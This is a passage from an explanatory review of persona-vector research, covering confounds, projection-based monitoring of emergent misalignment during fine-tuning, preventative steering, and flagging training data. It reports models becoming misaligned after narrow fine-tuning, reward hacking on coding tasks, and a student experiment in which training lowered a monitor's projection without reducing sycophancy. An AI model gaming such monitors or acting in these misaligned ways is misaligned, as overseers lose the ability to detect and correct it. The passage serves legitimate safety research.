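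The vectors also missed some changes in empathy. Telling Llama that it was a cynical person lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.55, more than twice as much as subtracting the vector did. Yet the cosine similarity between activations and the emotional-reactions vector never changed by more than 0.055 for any character or model the researchers tried. Monitoring this vector might therefore miss a model that had become colder in some other way.

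### Sycophancy as several behaviours

The usual description of sycophancy combines two behaviours. Izawa and colleagues' version describes a model that tries to satisfy users by "emphasizing praise and agreement". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates the two. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as that an answer is 5 when it is 6. In sycophantic praise, it tells the user that they are fantastic, whether or not the claim is right. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that the two are mechanistically separable in language models. If a vector is extracted from responses that do both, we can't tell from a high reading which behaviour produced it.

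The mix of behaviors that a persona vector captures also depends on what the model writes when prompted to show the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil responses into four types: harm as a means to an end, attacks after a challenge to the ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. The second and third types were rare, so the resulting vector mostly reflects sadism and harm as a means to an end. It might give a low reading for a model that calmly justifies atrocities for a noble cause.

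Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed breaking sycophancy down into personality traits from HEXACO, a model of personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. One of their hypotheses was that a model with more flexibility and sentimentality and less inquisitiveness would accommodate people's feelings without questioning their claims. If so, adding the flexibility and sentimentality vectors and subtracting the inquisitiveness vector should make a model more sycophantic.

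The results are preliminary. The researchers extracted vectors for the six dimensions and for sycophancy, using 200 pairs of prompts for each, in four small models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. They had not yet tested whether combining trait vectors changes behaviour. Similarities alone can't show that sycophancy is a combination of these traits, because several overlapping trait vectors can resemble the sycophancy vector through the same shared part.

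The sycophancy vector was also notably similar to the honesty-humility vector, which Jain and colleagues attribute to aspects such as modesty. This conflicts with the HEXACO model, in which flattering others to get what one wants is a mark of *low* honesty-humility. The vectors may reflect a deferential manner that modest and sycophantic responses share. The researchers plan to use more varied language and styles to reduce such entanglement.

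A year later, in *Gotta Catch them all*, the same team (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) prompted Gemma 2 to be sycophantic out of warmth, a desire for approval or a fear of conflict, and gave it the same 948 situations each time. A judge that saw only the responses identified the prompted motive 57.8% of the time, while a linear probe on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onward.

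The probe may have achieved its perfect score by detecting the system prompts, since each mode had its own. The researchers therefore also used situations that create different kinds of social pressure, without such prompts. A new probe reached 96.7%, although it could have been detecting the kind of situation. Stronger evidence comes from transferring probes between the two settings, where they still reached 81.7% after a correction for a constant difference between the settings. All three modes also shared a dominant direction. A single sycophancy vector probably tracks that shared direction, which may be enough to detect sycophancy but not to distinguish a conflict-averse model from a calculating one.

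### Removing a suspected direction

If researchers suspect that a reading depends on something other than the trait, they can find a direction for the suspected confound and remove it. For a confound direction u with a length of 1, they replace each activation a with

a′ = a − (a · u)u

so that every activation has a projection of 0 onto u. They then take the reading again. If the original effect disappears, the confound could explain it, and if the effect survives, something else must be contributing.

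In the earlier example of sycophancy and response length, a long response without sycophancy, at (1, 1, 2), and a short, sycophantic one, at (3, 1, 0), had the same projection onto the vector (2, 0, 2). Removing the length direction, (0, 0, 1), changes the activations to (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), which project to 0.71 and 2.12. The sycophantic response now correctly has the higher projection.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied this test to a truth probe. They trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to embody 15 historical characters, some of them generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. They then compared the probe's readings on falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with its readings on falsehoods about the same topics that the character would have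 rejected. Character training raised the readings for the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones by 0.201 in Llama and 0.089 in Qwen, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

The models might have come to represent the characters' beliefs as true, or the probe might have been responding to some other difference between the two kinds of statement, such as how typical they are of the era. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that separated the two kinds of statement. The gap shrank to 61% of its original size in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so the direction explains less than half of the effect. To check that the procedure didn't remove truth along with topic, they repeated it on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. Other tests had already indicated a shift in those models' truth readings, and the shift remained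 after the removal.

The 39% loss in Llama is surprising because the removed direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe, with a similarity of at most 0.06. But a small overlap can still bias a probe's readings when two groups differ greatly along the confound. If the similarity is 0.05 and the groups are 40 units apart along the topic direction, topic adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 to the difference between the groups' readings. Researchers who check only the angle between a persona vector and a suspected confound could therefore miss a large bias.

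The test has two main weaknesses. A model may represent a confound along several directions, so removing one can leave much of the confound in place. The confound direction may also contain some of the trait. For example, if researchers build a warmth direction from responses that are also flattering, removing it will weaken a sycophancy reading even if warmth did not contribute to that reading.

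### Agreement, confidence, warmth and role-play

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) demonstrated a confound in one sycophancy direction. In separate conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a user took each side of 25 topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets and whether the Earth is flat or round. A model that agrees with both sides is probably deferring to the user. Buchan computed the direction from the difference between the model's activations when it disagreed and when it agreed, a common way to build a vector for reducing sycophancy.

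Adding this vector reduced agreement by 88.9% on the topics where the model had sided with both users. It also reduced agreement with true statements by 14.3%, making the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round, for example. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often. Sycophantic and factual agreement also had equal projections onto the direction, so the projection could not distinguish them, even though other features of the activations did.

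Agreement with the user has not yet been shown to confound persona vectors, which come from a different contrast. It plausibly could, because prompts like those of Wu and Henriksson tell the model to agree with the user. A simple test would be to take readings from responses in which the model plainly agrees with a user who is right. These readings should be low if the vector measures sycophancy.

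For hallucination, the most likely confound is confidence. In Izawa and colleagues' description of the trait, the model fabricates details "to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative", so responses that fit it should sound confident. The vector might therefore give high readings for confident, correct answers and low readings for hesitant fabrications. Researchers could check by comparing its readings for true and false statements, each in a confident and a hedged version. If the vector measures hallucination, truth should affect the readings more than tone does.

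Hallucination may also cover more than one behaviour. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that most papers measure a single error rate, and it divides hallucination into confabulation and semantic illusion. Confabulation means filling a gap in one's knowledge with a false account. In psychology, a semantic illusion occurs when people overlook a false detail in a question. For example, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though the story is about Noah. A vector extracted by telling the model to invent answers is likely to capture confabulation but could miss semantic illusions.

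The evil and hallucination vectors may both respond to role-playing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke activations down into a large set of features, many of which researchers can label. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten most similar to each of the two vectors, and the paper suggests it may be a shared role-playing feature. The evidence is weak, since no feature had a similarity above 0.38 with any persona vector. But the idea fits Lu and colleagues' finding that persona vectors differ mainly in how close they are to the model's usual assistant character. The prompts for evil and hallucination both ask the model to abandon that character, while the opposing prompts mostly ask it to behave as usual. Removing the Assistant Axis and checking whether the evil vector still tracks malice would test this directly.

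A sycophancy direction may also measure warmth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that higher sycophancy scores correlated with higher ratings for empathy, agreeableness and extraversion. The raters may have confused warmth with sycophancy, or the more sycophantic chatbots may really have been warmer.

### When traits really go together

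Accurate vectors can overlap because the traits themselves may be correlated. Accurate measurements of height and weight are correlated, for example, because taller people tend to be heavier. Likewise, if a model that flatters users also tends to be warm, accurate readings of sycophancy and warmth should be correlated. Feng and colleagues defend their vectors in a similar way, attributing the overlaps to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that outgoing people are careless, rather than to faults in the vectors.

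*Activation-Space Personality Steering* offers some support for this defence. Steering became much less effective when the paper forced its Big Five vectors to be at right angles. The paper concludes that some traits depend on shared structure that the model needs in order to write coherently, and it finally separated only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. Removing all overlap can therefore remove part of a trait along with the confound.

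Two vectors could overlap because the training text contains a stereotype linking their traits, but that would not make the readings accurate. If the vector for carelessness partly represents being outgoing, its readings may often be roughly right, but it will overstate the carelessness of a sociable, meticulous response.

Researchers can distinguish the two possibilities by measuring the behaviours independently of the vectors. If human ratings of malice and dishonesty correlated at 0.4 across a set of responses while the projections correlated at 0.9, the traits would be related, but the vectors would exaggerate the relationship. The most informative responses are those in which only one of the traits is present, such as a cruel but truthful insult or a kind lie. If the projection onto the malice vector is high for the insult and low for the lie, the vector's overlap with dishonesty is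 much less of a concern. Without such a check, a rise in several projections after fine-tuning could mean either that several traits changed or that one change raised the projections onto several overlapping vectors.

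## How well projections track changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on further examples, and a measure of a trait should register any lasting changes this causes in the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers give the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning and project its activations onto a persona vector from the original model. The projection shift is the difference between the average projections before and after fine-tuning.

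### Two sources of a projection shift

A projection shift can arise because the fine-tuned model writes different text or because it processes the same text differently. Let s(M, T) be the average projection when model M reads text T. If the original model M₀ writes T₀ and the fine-tuned model M₁ writes T₁, the shift splits into two parts:

s(M₁, T₁) − s(M₀, T₀) = [s(M₀, T₁) − s(M₀, T₀)] + [s(M₁, T₁) − s(M₀, T₁)]

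The left-hand brackets measure the effect of the change in text, because the original model processes both sets of responses. Both models are given the same responses in the right-hand brackets, which therefore measure the effect of the change in processing. Suppose the average projection rises from 3 to 8, and the original model averages 7 on the fine-tuned model's responses. The text then accounts for 4 of the 5-point shift and the processing for 1.

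A judge reading the responses could also detect a change in the text, but could not see a change in processing, which might not affect what the model writes. The choice of tokens at which to measure the projection determines which kind of change a study can detect. If researchers measure it at the end of a fixed prompt, before the model has written anything, the whole shift comes from processing because the original and fine-tuned models have read the same text.

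### Fine-tuning on flawed data

Anthropic built several datasets to make its two test models more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. In the accompanying paper, Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic, its projection onto the sycophancy vector rose. Any measure of a trait needs to show this basic result. It is harder to explain away than the results with system prompts, because the fine-tuned model was not instructed to flatter anyone.

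One dataset contained maths questions with wrong answers, and a model trained on it showed all three traits. A developer who read the dataset might have expected worse maths, but probably not malice or flattery, so a warning based on the model's activations would have been useful.

The same result is a poor test of whether each vector tracks its own trait, because projections onto overlapping vectors would also rise together. A dataset that made a model more sycophantic but not more evil would provide better evidence if only the sycophancy projection rose.

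Anthropic's experiments with steering during training give causal evidence. Suppose a model's average projection onto the evil vector is 3, and the model needs a projection of 8 to reproduce some malicious training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection is about 8. If researchers instead add the vector throughout training to raise the projection by 5, the model can fit the examples while its own weights still produce 3. When they stop adding the vector after training, the projection returns to 3.

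Adding the persona vector during fine-tuning, which Anthropic calls preventative steering and compares to a vaccine, limited the unwanted changes in character. If movement along the vector were only a by-product of those changes, adding it artificially should not have reduced them. A comparison with random vectors would strengthen this argument, because any large added vector might interfere with learning from the bad examples.

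### Monitoring emergent misalignment

Anthropic designed these datasets after other researchers discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples causes harmful behaviour in many other areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

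Studies usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions selected by Betley and colleagues. A judge rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on these eight questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48.

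Repeating this evaluation throughout a training run takes a lot of compute. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether projections could show when the evaluation is needed. They used directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted each direction from contrasting system prompts, but took the activations at the last token of the prompt instead of averaging over responses.

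Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the partly trained model (a checkpoint) and recorded how far its average projection onto each direction had moved since the start of training. Because they used the same prompts each time and measured the projections before the model responded, the shifts reflect only changes in how the model processed the prompts.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a regression for each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. They fitted it on training runs with four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with three others. They defined a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 met this definition. The table compares several monitors. A random forest is a type of regression that combines many decision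 trees and can learn complicated rules.

| Input to the monitor | Type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts along seven traits | Random forest | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.989 |
| Shifts along seven traits | Linear | 36 (16.6%) | 53 (21.1%) | 0.936 |
| Shift along an evil persona vector | Linear | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) | 0.939 |
| Total distance moved in any direction | Random forest | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.959 |
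| Training loss | Random forest | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) | 0.763 |

The best monitor made very few mistakes, partly because of the choice of traits. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with seven unrelated to safety, such as formality and humour, the random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. It missed 43.9% when they used random directions.

The evil persona vector flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. It did as well overall as the seven traits did with the same linear regression, so much of the best monitor's advantage seems to come from how the random forest combines the shifts. In these runs, the total distance moved had a higher AUROC than the evil vector, even though it contains no information about traits.

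A further experiment shows that the seven-trait monitor does more than detect large changes. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless answers to the prompts in a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. Fine-tuning on the dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.46% for the harmless answers. In Llama, the harmless training moved the seven projections 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

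The monitor detected misalignment but rarely gave early warning of it. In 24 runs where the misalignment rate crossed 6%, it raised the alarm before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It would therefore be mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints need a full evaluation.

The monitor also depended on having dangerous examples in its calibration data. When the researchers refitted it without any of the harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the extreme-sports data as well raised the miss rate to 68%. A monitor calibrated on runs from well-behaved models also failed when the starting model was already misaligned. A projection shift only measures change since the start of fine-tuning, so a model can stay misaligned without any shift.

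These results support using projections as inputs to a detector, which is a weaker claim than that each projection measures its trait. Nghiem and colleagues describe the seven traits as a joint coordinate system, not as separate behavioural probes. When they ranked the traits by their contribution to the predictions, the rankings for different models had a median correlation of only 0.04.

### The shift that most fine-tuning shares

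Harmless fine-tuning can also shift projections. In the runs that Nghiem and colleagues used for calibration, a single pattern, in which projections fell for harmlessness and helpfulness and rose for power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven shifts. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems produced a weaker form of the same pattern as training on harmful medical advice. Two Llama runs moved equally far along this pattern, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned after one run and 29.2% after the other.

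Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait. They measured how fine-tuning changed the average activation at layer 31 on 50 neutral prompts. The changes in all 24 models shared one direction, which they call the drift axis, and it accounted for about 52% of each change's length. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosine similarities, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

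Two fine-tuning runs can seem to change a model in similar ways because they share a large change, even when the rest of their changes are opposite. Suppose training for kindness moves activations by (6, 3) and training for cruelty moves them by (6, −3). The cosine similarity between these changes is 0.6, but subtracting the shared part, (6, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which point in opposite directions.

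Hunter and colleagues removed the drift axis and looked at pairs of traits that tended to move in opposite directions in the models' behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The activation changes for these traits were still no more opposed than those for random pairs.

As with altruism and selfishness in Sun and Zhang's games, this raises the possibility that a trait and its opposite are not two ends of one line. But the evidence is indirect, because caring and acquiring resources aren't literal opposites and the researchers did not project the changes onto persona vectors. They also tested only one model, using an earlier version of their dataset.

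In their main experiments, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the behaviour of Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model. They averaged the side effects of all the fine-tuning runs on each of 24 traits. The model tended to show less concern for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. These average side effects correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the chat model and its base model, the version before training as an assistant. Fine-tuning therefore seems to undo part of the assistant training, whatever trait it targets.

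The undoing of assistant training cannot explain the drift axis in the activation test, because those 24 models started from a base model, which had no such training. The axis may instead reflect something the training examples had in common, such as their question-and-answer format.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that fine-tuning moved a chat model's activations back toward those of its base model. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on secure code, using two training methods for each. In all four resulting models, the change in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction from the chat model to the base model. Only one of the four became noticeably misaligned, so this movement does not by itself indicate misalignment.

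Researchers can account for drift unrelated to the trait by training a second copy of the model on harmless examples in the same format and subtracting its projection shift from the first copy's. If the sycophancy projection rises by 4 after training on flattering responses and by 3 after training on ordinary ones, only 1 point of the rise is specific to the flattery.

After this correction, several projections may still rise together because several behaviours have changed. Hunter and colleagues succeeded in strengthening or weakening one trait through prompting or training in 237 attempts. Across these attempts, the other traits changed by a median of 27% as much as the targeted trait. Some side effects were unexpected. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

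### Dependence on the training method

Drake and Eberstadt used full fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. They defined a misalignment direction as the average activation for misaligned responses minus the average for aligned ones, and compared it with the change in activations after training on insecure code.

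| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine similarity between the change and the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The training examples were the same in every row, so these differences could be detected from the activations but not by reading the data. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank addition is too limited to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so the model falls back on a malicious character it can already represent. With more capacity, it could learn the skill without adopting that character.

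Shared drift is unlikely to explain the positive values. The misalignment direction had an average similarity of about 0.04 with the direction between the chat and base models, so even a fine-tuning change with a similarity of 0.8 to that second direction would gain only about 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.03 from it. LoRA training on secure code also produced a value of about zero. However, the misalignment direction came from LoRA models trained on insecure code, including those it was then used to assess, which may have inflated their values.

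The negative value is harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the chat model in the same direction by almost as much (an average of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code), so the fall reflects the training method rather than the examples, and doesn't show that insecure code made the model better behaved. Full fine-tuning also doesn't prevent misalignment in general. When Drake and Eberstadt used it with harmful medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned.

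The fine-tuning method also affects where to set the threshold for an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on LoRA runs and then applied it to full fine-tuning. It still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the original threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones. The projections reached their final level within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so the same shift no longer indicated the same amount of misalignment.

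### Subtracting the direction and removing it

If adding a vector during training prevents a trait, subtracting it might encourage the trait. Drake and Eberstadt found this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. After training without steering, 24.2% of the model's answers were misaligned. Subtracting the misalignment direction throughout training raised the rate to 49.7%, and the result held in three training runs. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

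The earlier case, in which a model has a projection of 3 and needs 8 to fit the malicious examples, helps explain why. If researchers subtract 5 during training, the weights have to produce 13 to reach 8. When the subtraction stops after training, the model's projection is 13. This fits Anthropic's explanation of preventative steering, and the results with random vectors show that the effect depends on the vector's direction.

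Subtraction lowers every projection by a fixed amount, which changes in the weights can offset. Removing the direction instead sets the projection to zero whatever the weights are, so changing them to compensate has no benefit.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried removing a small set of directions, rather than a single one, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To extract the directions, Nadaf had the model write a response once, then read it after each of two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical in both cases, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker, not from the response's length, tone or vocabulary.

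Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally led to 27.7% misaligned answers. When Nadaf removed the directions throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when he removed the same number of random directions. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the directions influence emergent misalignment in this model.

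The removal had a serious side effect in that the model also stopped giving the harmful advice in its training data, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may have been unable to learn from the examples at all, which would have left it with nothing to generalize. Nadaf points out that the scores for the narrow behaviour and for broad misalignment come from the same alignment ratings, so the two results aren't independent. In a separate test, he removed the directions only after training, while the model was generating text. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment, so much of the harmful behaviour either did not depend on these directions or could still arise through others.

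Steering with a persona vector or removing its direction during training can make the projection useless as a monitor. While the direction is being removed, the projection is zero by construction. Subtracting the vector can keep the projection low even as training makes the weights produce more of the trait. A developer would have to measure the projection with the intervention turned off and compare it with the model's behaviour.

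### A narrower range of characters

A projection shift measures how far fine-tuning moves a model along a line, but fine-tuning may also change how the model distinguishes characters. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that this happens in emergent misalignment. On their account, a misaligned model may have adopted a darker character, become less able to portray characters consistently, or both.

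Four large models played 100 characters and answered a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each character. Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character also gave less consistent answers to the same question. Averaged over the four models, a measure of consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so much of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

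A projection shift could miss such changes, because it compares only averages and not the spread around them.

Costa and Vicente also examined activations in Qwen3-235B while it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They estimated how many directions the variation between characters effectively occupied, using the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of variation. With two equal variances, such as 5 and 5, the ratio is 100 / 50 = 2. With variances of 9 and 1 it is 100 / 82 ≈ 1.2, because one direction dominates. Moving every character by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged, so it captures something that a projection shift cannot.

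At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than before fine-tuning. This fall was about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point. Researchers usually take persona-vector readings nearer the middle of a model, and these results give little reason to think that the vectors have stopped working there. The comparison used only one training run for each kind of code.

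### When training rewards a low trait score

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Developers also shape a model's character by training it on people's preferences between responses, as in direct preference optimization, or by rewarding it for responses that score well, as in reinforcement learning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the suppression of traits after pretraining occurred mainly during direct preference optimization. When Hunter and colleagues strengthened the same traits by both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the side effects of the two methods differed, with a correlation of only 0.42.

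Projections may be less reliable under reinforcement learning, because a model that loses reward whenever a judge detects sycophancy only has to write text that the judge doesn't flag. Learning to imitate sycophantic text, by contrast, requires the model to develop activations that produce it.

A small student project at Stanford tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data were 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user always claimed that the wrong answer was right. In one condition, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In another, the student subtracted from this reward one hundredth of the judge's rating of how far the response deferred to the user's claim. The student then compared each trained model with the original on 200 new questions, using the judge's ratings and the average projection at layer 20.

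| Reward | Change in judge's score (0–100) | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Correctness with deference penalty, run 1 | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness with deference penalty, run 2 | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Correctness with deference and projection penalties | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

With the deference penalty, the judge found less sycophancy, but the projection indicated slightly more. This happened in both runs, and the projection also rose at four other layers. The vector could strongly increase sycophancy, since adding it to the original model at strength 2 had raised the judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90.

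The student also checked whether the shift came from the text of the responses or from how the trained model processed it. For the first run, the projection rose by 0.32 when the original model processed the trained model's responses, and by 0.29 when the trained model did. The text therefore accounted for the whole shift, and the change in processing contributed −0.03, which is indistinguishable from noise. The model had not learned to hide sycophancy in its activations; the judge's scores and the projections differed on the same text.

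The judge's scores and the projections may have measured different things. The judge rated only whether a response deferred to the user's stated answer, while the prompts for extracting the vector also asked for praise, validation and flattery. A response that rejected the user's answer in a warmer tone could therefore get a lower judge score and a higher projection. The student had first tried a rubric for flattery and validation, but it gave scores near zero on these short answers, so any change in tone was probably subtle. The project's two descriptions of the extraction are also inconsistent. In one, the vector came from averages over responses, and in the other, it came from the last token. If the second is correct, the vector and the projections came from different kinds of token.

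Adding the projection to the penalty lowered the projection by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, but did not significantly change the judge's score, so it seems to have lowered the measurement without reducing the trait. About 73% of the fall came from changes in the text, and this time 27% came from changes in how the model processed the same words. The weighting encouraged this outcome, because lowering the projection by one standard deviation increased the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0. A smaller weight on the projection might have reduced both measures, but the student did not try one.

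These effects are small and come from one model, one trait and one task. The original model's projections had a standard deviation of 2.22, so the increases of 0.292 and 0.216 are only 0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations. The significance tests treat the 200 questions as the sample, and only the deference penalty had a second training run. The comparison also uses averages, and the average judge score and average projection can move in opposite directions even if both measures mostly rank the responses in the same order of sycophancy.

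*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a different result for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. In models trained on coding problems, projections onto a direction extracted for taking shortcuts moved with the models' use of shortcuts. The directions themselves barely changed. For each of three concepts, the directions extracted before and after reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, whether or not the model had been able to cheat.

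The two results are compatible, because the rewards created different pressures. In the coding tasks, shortcuts earned reward, so training did not push the model to disguise them. In the student project, the reward depended directly on how sycophantic the text looked to a judge. The directions also differed, since one represented a way of solving coding problems and the other a social trait that covers several behaviours. Training the same model with both kinds of reward, and scoring its responses separately for deference and flattery, would help show which difference matters.

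## Predicting trait changes from training data

Researchers can measure a projection shift only after fine-tuning, but developers want to know beforehand which examples will make the model more sycophantic. Anthropic's method flags such examples using the projection difference, which requires only the training data, the original model and a persona vector.

### The model's own response as a baseline

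A training example consists of a prompt x and a response y for the model to imitate. To calculate the projection difference, researchers also have the original model write its own response, y′, to the same prompt. If a(x, y) is the model's average activation over a response and v is the persona vector, the projection difference is

d = [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't divide by the vector's length. Omitting this step doesn't change how a given vector ranks the examples. The value for a whole dataset is the average over its examples.

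The earlier sycophancy vector, (3, 4), has a length of 5. In a hypothetical training example, a user shares a weak business plan and the training response praises it. The activation for this response is (6, 5), which projects to (3 × 6 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 7.6. The model's own response is polite but points out the plan's flaws. Its activation is (3, 2), which projects to 3.4, so the projection difference is 7.6 − 3.4 = 4.2.

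In a second example, a user has just passed an exam, and the training response congratulates them warmly. It also projects to 7.6. But the model would have congratulated the user without any training, and its own response has an activation of (4, 6), which projects to 7.2, so the projection difference is only 0.4. Fine-tuning makes the training response more likely, so the model has little to learn when it would already have written something similar. If we used only the projection of the training response, the two examples would look equally risky.

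Subtracting the baseline also removes the prompt's effect on both projections, such as that of an emotional topic, but not differences in style between the training responses and the model's own. If the training responses are more cheerful and the vector partly tracks cheerfulness, the projection difference will be too high.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored the training data of three open models without this baseline. They projected each example onto a sycophancy direction and subtracted only the average over all the training data. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. However, the top datasets tended to contain named people and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual, so the scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone.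 Yang and colleagues describe high scores as suggestive, not as proof that the data cause sycophancy, and they did not retrain the models without the top datasets.

### Anthropic's test on real conversations

Anthropic first tried the method on the datasets it had built to induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and reports that the method predicted well which dataset would induce which trait. These datasets were designed to have strong effects, and real data are a harder test, so Anthropic then tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models.

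For each trait, "Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" fine-tuned separate models on samples with high projection differences, samples with low ones, and a random set that controlled for the general effects of fine-tuning. Models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random set, and models trained on the low group typically showed less.

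This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two measurements, because Anthropic chose the data by projection difference and then observed what training did. But the experiment compared groups from the two ends of the range, so it provides little evidence about how well the method ranks the many samples in between, or whether it can pick out a single harmful example. It would also be useful to know whether the samples selected for sycophancy also raised evil and hallucination. If they did, the method would be identifying generally bad data.

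A developer could instead ask a language model to read the data and remove anything sycophantic. Anthropic used this kind of filter to remove samples that explicitly showed the trait, then repeated the experiment on the rest. The pattern held, so the projection difference contained information that the filter had missed. The monitoring experiments lacked this kind of comparison with a text-only method. The comparison still somewhat favors the projection difference, because the filter looked for samples that *show* a trait, and a judge asked which samples would *teach* the trait might have caught more.

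Some of the flagged samples were surprising. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and samples in which a model answered an underspecified query promoted hallucination. Both results make some sense, because a model that plays a romantic partner goes along with what the user wants, and a model that answers a vague question without asking for details has to guess. However, the sycophancy vector could instead be responding to the affectionate language in role-play. Training a model only on the role-play samples, then testing it for flattery in ordinary conversations, would help settle this.

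### Influence functions and Concept Influence

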